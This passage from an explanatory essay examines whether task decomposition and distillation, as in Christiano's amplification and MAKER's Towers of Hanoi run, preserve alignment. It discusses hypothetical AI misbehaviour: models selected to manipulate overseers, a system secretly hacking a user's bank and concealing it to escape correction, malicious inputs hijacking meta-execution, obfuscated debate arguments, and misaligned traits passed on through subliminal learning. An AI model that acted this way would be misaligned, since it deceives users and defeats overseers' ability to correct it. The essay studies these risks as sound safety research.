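Voting on complete solutions would not work nearly as well. If one call has to write all thousand steps, only about one attempt in 23,000 is correct, so a vote would hardly ever include two correct solutions. Meyerson and colleagues show that, for a fixed chance of success, the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps given to each call. With one step per call, the cost grows only in proportion to s × ln s, where s is the number of steps in the task. This reason for using small pieces applies whatever the size of the context window.

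### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests by other researchers, leading reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks (at most 63 moves) and almost always failed with more.

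In MAKER, each call makes a single move. It receives the positions of the disks, the previous move and a strategy that is the same for every call, and it returns the next move and the new positions. The usual strategy for an even number of disks is to move the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction, make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk, and repeat. The researchers chose both the strategy and the division into single moves.

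The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, because its error rate was comparable to those of more advanced models and the run would cost thousands of dollars less than with the other proprietary models they considered. They required a lead of three votes, so the run needed more than three million calls. It finished without an error.

A few lines of ordinary code solve the same puzzle almost at once. Meyerson and colleagues point this out, and explain that they wanted to test whether a system of language models can carry out a very long procedure. The result is impressive on that question. Their claim that no single-agent system can solve the task holds only if the agent has to write out each move itself, because an agent that could write and run a program would solve it easily.

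### Errors that every voter shares

Voting removes errors only if the calls make them independently. Suppose that on one step out of a thousand, something about the wording leads the model to the wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority vote of three calls gets this step wrong 65% of the time, and the rule that requires a lead of three votes gets it wrong 77% of the time. More votes make the result worse. Under the second rule, the whole task succeeds at most 23% of the time even if the other 999 steps are perfect, in which case the model's average error rate is only 0.06% per step.

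Meyerson and colleagues checked whether separate calls tended to fail on the same moves. In two runs on 10,000 sample moves, no move went wrong both times. In the full task of a million moves, with an error rate of about one in a thousand, the first two votes should both be wrong by chance on only one or two moves. They were both wrong considerably more often when the researchers accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, and bad formatting was often a sign of the same confused reasoning. The final system discarded both kinds of answer and asked again, which removed some of the shared errors. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, and the researchers found no apparent reason why a few moves were so much harder than the rest.

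The method also needs answers that a program can compare. A program can easily check whether two calls move the same disk to the same peg. But another model would have to judge whether two estimates of a bridge's cost or two summaries of a chapter agree, and that model might make the same mistakes as the calls that produced them.

Meyerson and colleagues suggest that extreme decomposition could be safer as well as more reliable, partly because small models can do most of the work. They did not measure safety, and voting would not remove an unwanted tendency that the model shows in every call.

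### Whether the groups understood more than their members

These systems are the best evidence so far for the decomposability claim. MAKER completed a procedure that a single call could not have written out correctly, and the recursive system did better than GPT-5 on a text that GPT-5 could read in full. Habryka's challenge now has reasonable answers, most clearly when a task has a lot of material and its parts depend little on each other. But Christiano's 50% prediction was about decomposition more generally, and the results for CodeQA and maths without hints show that the benefit is far from general.

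MAKER comes closest to the group that worried Yudkowsky, since a call can move disk 3 without information about what the million moves are for. But he had ruled out this kind of case. The calls carry out a known algorithm, like the immortal dog at its Turing machine, and any insight in the solution is in the strategy that every call receives. In his 2023 post, Christiano also set aside cases in which the calls are just "cogs in the Turing machine", because research on agents built from comprehensible parts has little relevance to them. The models also didn't lack the relevant ideas, since they most often suggested this same strategy when nobody supplied one.

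In the other two systems, by contrast, one strong model plans the entire task and hands pieces to weaker ones. GPT-5, as the root, may never read most of the text, but it decides what to look for and how to combine the results. The helpers read the text without needing the plan. Although information is spread across the models, the understanding of the task is mostly in the planner. Wentworth suspected that something similar is true of successful companies.

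None of the three studies addresses the distributed-understanding claim. Classifying questions, listing board members and moving disks all use concepts that each call already has, and none of the researchers checked whether a group of calls could supply a concept that its members lacked. The Hessian-free challenge required the group to invent a method, whereas Meyerson and colleagues deliberately separated insight (finding a strategy) from execution and tested only execution.

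In a preliminary version of MAKER, model calls also decide how to divide the task. Some propose ways to split it into two simpler tasks, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats until the pieces are small enough to solve. This gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, which language models are notoriously bad at doing directly. But the model had, in effect, already learned from textbooks how to break multiplication into steps.

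## What the results can and cannot show about preserving alignment

The experiments so far measured whether groups of model calls get right answers. Christiano's scheme also requires that alignment be preserved when the calls are combined and when the group is distilled into a model. Either step could fail on its own. Aligned calls could jointly produce something harmful, or a model could copy an aligned group perfectly during training and behave differently afterwards.

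### What a test would need

A test of both steps would need five things that an ordinary benchmark doesn't provide:

| Requirement | Reason for it | What a benchmark usually has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes whose alignment is known | Without this, nobody can tell whether the group kept, lost or never had it | Ordinary models whose aims nobody has established |
| Work that no node understands as a whole | A node that understands the whole task can notice harm by itself | Questions that a single call could understand |
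| Pressure that could produce misaligned optimization | Good behaviour means little if misbehaving gains nothing | One right answer, so that misbehaving only lowers the score |
| At least one round of distillation | The copy may differ from the group in ways that its training never revealed | The group's own answers |
| A trustworthy measure of the whole | Approval of each part doesn't settle whether the result is good | An answer key that covers only correctness |

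A benchmark score only counts correct answers. Two groups that each classify 95% of a list correctly get the same score, even if one of them would mislead its users when it had something to gain.

It is hard to establish that the nodes are aligned, because alignment depends on both what a system does and what it is able to do. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), Stuart Armstrong gives the example of a spam filter, which is aligned as long as it can't influence which messages people send or receive. Let T[n] be the tasks that developers give to the model A[n], and P[n] the policies it can choose from. Armstrong accepts that some process could keep the next model, A[n+1], aligned on the old tasks T[n] with the old policies P[n]. But the scheme requires A[n+1] to be aligned on T[n+1] with P[n+1], because each round gives the new model larger tasks and more ways to carry them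 out. A test that reuses the previous round's tasks would miss these new cases.

Armstrong also describes how pressure towards bad behaviour could arise unintentionally. Suppose a person asks several copies of a model for a plan and stops as soon as one of them produces a plan the person likes. Developers then train the next model on the result. After a few rounds, they have selected for models that win approval quickly, and Armstrong expects such models to be very good at manipulating the person. Inspecting the models for corruption doesn't remove the pressure, because inspection favours models that look uncorrupted.

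Wei Dai replied that the scheme is supposed to pass on corrigibility rather than a full set of human values. Corrigibility here means being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. A model might learn it slightly wrong and still have no motive to manipulate anyone. He added that this advantage might turn out to be illusory.

### How far a success should move anyone

Some illustrative numbers show how little a good score says about preservation. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a scheme preserves alignment. They expect the amplified system to succeed on a benchmark with 80% probability if it does and 75% if it doesn't. The two figures are close because a misaligned system can usually count, search and calculate as well as an aligned one. If the system succeeds, the probability that alignment is preserved becomes

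(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.75) ≈ 0.31

Ten benchmark successes would raise the probability that the system is aligned from 30% to about 45% if they were independent evidence. They wouldn't be independent, because a misaligned system that can do one benchmark can probably do similar ones. A test designed to separate aligned from misaligned systems would give much stronger evidence. If aligned systems passed it 80% of the time and misaligned ones 20%, a single pass would raise the probability from 30% to about 63%.

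Success could even be slight evidence against preserved alignment. Yudkowsky suspected that groups would reach the hardest results by methods their members don't understand. If misaligned systems succeed 80% of the time and aligned ones 75%, success lowers the probability that alignment was preserved from 30% to about 29%.

Failure to produce capability is more informative than success, because the scheme requires both capability and alignment. Suppose there is a 50% chance that dividing tasks can produce the necessary capability, and a 30% chance that alignment survives if it does. The scheme has a 15% chance of working. If researchers established that dividing tasks could never produce the capability, the scheme's chance of working would fall to zero, and nobody would need to study whether alignment survives. If they established that it could, the scheme's chance of working would rise to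 30% and stay there until somebody produced evidence about alignment. The chance of a capable but misaligned system would also rise, from 35% to 70%.

A disappointing result on one task, such as Ought's relay, doesn't establish a general failure, of course.

### Losing the overseer's idea of helpfulness

Alignment is supposed to pass from the human overseer to the models as corrigibility, so the overseer must be able to apply that idea to each piece of work. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai (2018) argued that this may become impossible when the pieces are small. He compared the overseer to a translator, who knows far more about a language than they can explain and can use that knowledge only when they see a sentence in context. If a hundred translators each receive one word, the group can't use most of what any one of them knows. People may also understand helpfulness in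 ways they can't fully explain, and apply that understanding mainly while thinking about what a request means.

Small pieces were supposed to make the system more secure, because a short message leaves less room for manipulative content. Christiano knew that they would also make the system less capable, but proposed accepting this. He called the result an impoverished overseer, able to respond only to the billion most common queries. Wei Dai expected such an overseer to take requests too literally and miss their ambiguity. For example, if a user asked for help making money, the system might secretly hack into the user's bank because it failed to infer that the user would object.

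Christiano replied under the post that this would be a failure of competence that a competent system should easily avoid. In his view, it would be a failure of corrigibility only if the system concealed the hack to escape correction. He wanted to rule out that sort of behaviour reliably, and hoped that a system without it would tend to move towards good outcomes once it was competent enough.

A lot depends on which questions the nodes ask. Christiano considered it dangerous to ask which behaviour is best according to a given set of values, because a node that reasons backwards from a goal may conclude that it should stop the user from interfering. He preferred to have the node ask what it should do, given its best guess about the user's values, because it could then recognize that stopping the user would be bad. He did not claim that the group would inherit this caution automatically, and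 wrote that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned."

Another participant described a trade-off in how much information each node receives. Nodes that receive a lot may be competent but pursue bad outcomes. Nodes that receive very little may be safe in that respect but too incompetent to be useful. He was unsure whether any amount in between would make nodes both safe and competent enough.

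This trade-off also applies to language models. A model answering one short question can still draw on everything it has learned about what people want, but the question may not require any of that knowledge. For example, a MAKER call that moves a single disk doesn't involve a user's wishes. Anthropic's research system avoids this problem by giving each agent a substantial assignment, but this loses most of the security that small pieces were meant to provide.

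Researchers could test Wei Dai's objection directly by giving a group requests with an obvious but unstated limit, such as planning a budget trip for someone who has just mentioned a broken leg. They could then count how often the group ignores the limit as the pieces of each task get smaller.

### Safe parts that run an unsafe program

Christiano's meta-execution is a version of amplification built from very small messages. A message can contain pointers to other messages, and a node must query another node to find out what a pointer refers to. No node reads enough text for an attacker to corrupt it easily.

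A critic pointed out in 2018 that this protects the individual nodes but not the group as a whole. Nodes that pass pointers around can simulate a Turing machine, with one pointer standing for its tape and another for the position of its head. The group can therefore run any program in principle, and a malicious input might make it run the attacker's. Even if every node were a safe model that followed its instructions correctly, their harmless answers could add up to a harmful result. Hackers already take over ordinary software in a similar way, by stringing together fragments of a program's own legitimate code.

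The critic conceded that a particular group might not run whatever program it receives, even if the framework allows it. Malicious inputs might also be hard to find or rarely work. But small messages make such an input harder to notice, because no node sees enough of it. Keeping messages small may therefore make the whole system less secure while protecting each node.

In the recursive language models of 2025, the main call writes and runs code, so showing that such a system can run any program doesn't require pointers and tapes. The theoretical argument still doesn't establish how likely an attack is. To estimate that, researchers would have to search for inputs that corrupt the group's output while each node's answer looks acceptable by itself.

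### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A group can also go wrong by approving a bad argument. Researchers have studied this most closely in debate, a related scheme in which two AI systems defend different answers before a human judge. As in amplification, the judge evaluates a large claim through smaller ones. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests with human debaters on physics questions. Dishonest debaters could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano had no remedy, and thought the problem might be an important limit on both debate and iterated amplification.

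Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it has smaller factors, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that these factors exist can choose a suitable number X and make two claims: there is no prime factor below X, and there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to find out which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain why finding factors is so much harder than testing whether they exist.

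The physics arguments were more troubling because honest and dishonest ones looked alike. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then repeats the process. The honest side can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which a dishonest opponent can also say about a sound argument. Checking steps at random doesn't help much, because if one of 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 50 has a 5% chance of finding it.

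Every node in an amplified system could be honest and careful and still help approve such an argument, since almost every node would correctly report that its own step looked fine. The argument would most likely come from a model trained to win the group's approval, so the danger is greatest where training already rewards persuasion. Reading that model's written reasoning would help only if the reasoning were faithful, and perhaps not even then, because the model may not have identified the flaw.

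*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution. One system, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then chooses a subclaim on which to continue the debate. Suppose exactly one of 100 subclaims is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator can give each a probability of 99%. The prover has no better estimate, so it can't gain by disputing any one of these figures, but together they imply that something in the argument is probably wrong.

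Under the paper's scoring rules, a dishonest prover can expect almost no reward, even against an estimator with similar computing power. The proof that an honest prover can win also assumes that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. This can hold for a conclusion supported by many independent pieces of evidence, but not for a long proof in which every step must hold. When the assumption fails, the rules still discourage dishonesty, but they may not reward a true answer.

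Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view on whether obfuscated arguments threaten task-decomposition schemes. The proof assumes that the estimator knows roughly what the prover knows, so a much stronger prover could still hide things. It also relies on the human judge at the bottom of the tree. If people consistently rate unpleasant claims as improbable, for example, a prover can choose subclaims that exploit this bias. The researchers still had to turn the rules into a practical training method.

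### What a distilled model can inherit

Distillation is supposed to be safe because developers train the model narrowly, on the group's answers and nothing else. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that makes this harder to take for granted. They called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

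1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and think about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, such as 845, 778, 982.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers train a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, and then ask it to name its favourite animal.

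The student sometimes becomes much more likely to choose cats, although its training data never mentioned an animal. Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting with the same parameters. Training that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's can then also make its other behaviour more like the teacher's.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the two models need to have in common. They trained many students on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal, and compared them with control students trained on lists from models without one. Most of the comparisons below use Pythia, a family of small open models:

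| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

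Transfer between different models is therefore possible but usually weak. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise describes the effect as most consistent when both models derive from the same model, but possible across different models when the training questions cover many subjects.

To look for the signal in the numbers, Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A person checking such data for signs of a preference would have nothing obvious to look for.

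Subliminal learning can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student model that named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% of answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training data, but in only 19.9% when that instruction named a different chatbot, and in 12.9% with no instruction. They attribute the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model and leaves its original parameters unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues did find it after full training, though in a model with only 160 million parameters, so LoRA may strengthen the effect but doesn't seem to be necessary.

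A trait can also leave traces in a student that simple questions do not reveal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers added a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the teacher's internal activity to influence it. Students trained on the teacher's output always learned something close to this pattern, even when their answers did not show the trait.

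*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied how misaligned behaviour can pass from teacher to student through benign data. It found that the teacher determined the direction of the change in the student's behaviour and the data determined its size. If that holds generally, an aligned teacher should tend to pass on good traits as well, which would help the scheme preserve alignment.

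These results don't refute the premise that an aligned group produces an aligned copy, since the teachers already had the unwanted trait. They do show that narrow training data doesn't guarantee a narrow change in behaviour. Amplification could be especially prone to passing on unwanted traits, because developers may well train the new model from the same starting point as the nodes. Suppose the nodes have a slight bias that a human overseer always corrects before the group gives its answer. The group would behave well, but a model trained on the nodes' text might inherit the bias without the overseer who corrected it. The teachers in these studies were single models, so this possibility remains untested.

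Newer training methods may matter too. In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote its own text and the teacher supplied probabilities for each next word. This transferred the preference in fewer training steps than training on the number lists did. Reusing a few hundred different pieces of text many times produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. Developers increasingly use this method because it teaches a student efficiently.

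### Whether a rough imitation is good enough

In 2018, Yudkowsky warned that an inexact imitation of a person could have properties that people can't detect. He had argued in a 2017 exchange that any learning system powerful enough to predict complicated human judgments would be powerful enough to contain a dangerous optimizer. Christiano answered that the first nodes would be less capable than people and similar in kind to the AI systems of the day. He said that anyone who thought such systems could not take part in amplification should be willing to make that prediction.

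Results with language models support part of Christiano's view. The models first learn by predicting text, most of it written by people, and they have been useful for handling subtasks without coming close to imitating people exactly. In OpenAI's book project, the failures the researchers described were ordinary mistakes, not signs of a hidden aim. Developers can evidently start dividing tasks among models without a near-perfect imitation of a person, or the powerful and untrusted AI that could produce one.

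The warning about undetectable properties still applies. Subliminal learning is a small example, because a preference can survive in data after a program has removed every visible trace of it. The book project and similar studies also gave models little to gain from harmful behaviour, so they would have found only ordinary mistakes whether or not alignment was preserved.

The strongest models are now reasoning models, which learn from rewards for correct answers as well as from imitation, so they lose some of the safety that Yudkowsky saw in copying a trustworthy person. Their success fits his view that outperforming people is easier than copying them exactly.

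His remaining objection concerns how capable the nodes must be. In 2018 he wrote that a person with an IQ of 100 will not build an aligned person with an IQ of 140, even in a thousand years, and concluded that a node able to build something better and aligned would already be very smart and dangerous. Christiano's proposal relied on small steps. Developers trying to build an aligned system with an IQ of 200 would already have an aligned one at 199. Today's models show that developers can start with fairly weak nodes, but no experiment has tracked alignment through a long series of such steps.

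### Testing the step from parts to whole

*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) treats part of the preservation claim as a hypothesis that researchers should test. The hypothesis, called part-to-complete generalization, is that if the solutions to the subtasks are aligned, the complete solution will be too. In the proposed system, a powerful planning model divides a hard task into subtasks that an aligned, human-level AI can solve and judge. The planner combines the solutions, and a program checks whether the result is correct. The planner's reward is the score from this check plus the scores for the subtasks. Nobody judges whether the complete solution is aligned, so the planner has to learn the standards used to judge the subtask solutions and apply them to the whole.

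Their example is a system that books a restaurant for a group. It has three harmless functions: one asks a person for their preferred restaurants, one finds a restaurant that suits everyone, and one books a table. The aligned version asks everyone, finds a suitable restaurant and books a table there. The unaligned version books a table at every restaurant anyone names and only then looks for one that suits the whole group. If five people each name four restaurants, it could make 20 bookings. Both versions might pass a check that covers only whether the group has a table at a suitable restaurant.

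Mai and colleagues suggest three ways to make good combinations more likely. Developers could restrict how the planner combines solutions, for instance by forbidding one loop inside another, which would have prevented the extra bookings. They could keep subtasks near the limit of what the judge understands, because very small subtasks leave more of the important decisions to the combining step. The planner could also summarize the complete solution for the judge, though this is risky because the judge would rely on the planner's own account of its work.

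Mai and colleagues suggest testing whether alignment carries over by giving the system feedback from non-experts on the parts and then evaluating its performance on tasks that experts understand. This makes it possible to test the system on work that the nodes can't understand but a judge can. Experiments on risky tasks in medicine or finance, for example, could use weak nodes and specialist judges. The researchers propose this test but don't report results from it, and they acknowledge that it doesn't address whether the planner's own aims are good.

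Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested whether dividing a task helps people judge AI systems' behaviour and answers, but not whether it preserves alignment. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. In one arrangement, a model split each question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

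| Questions | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Those that the model got wrong when working alone | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Unsafe plans by AI agents | 89.7% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy rose slightly because people did better on questions the model already got right. They did much worse on questions it got wrong, where an overseer's independent judgment is most valuable. On one set of questions, the model had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison of conditions does not establish that the assistance caused the differences. If it did, an overseer who used similar assistance to check a group's alignment could become more accurate on average but miss more of the cases in which the group had gone wrong.
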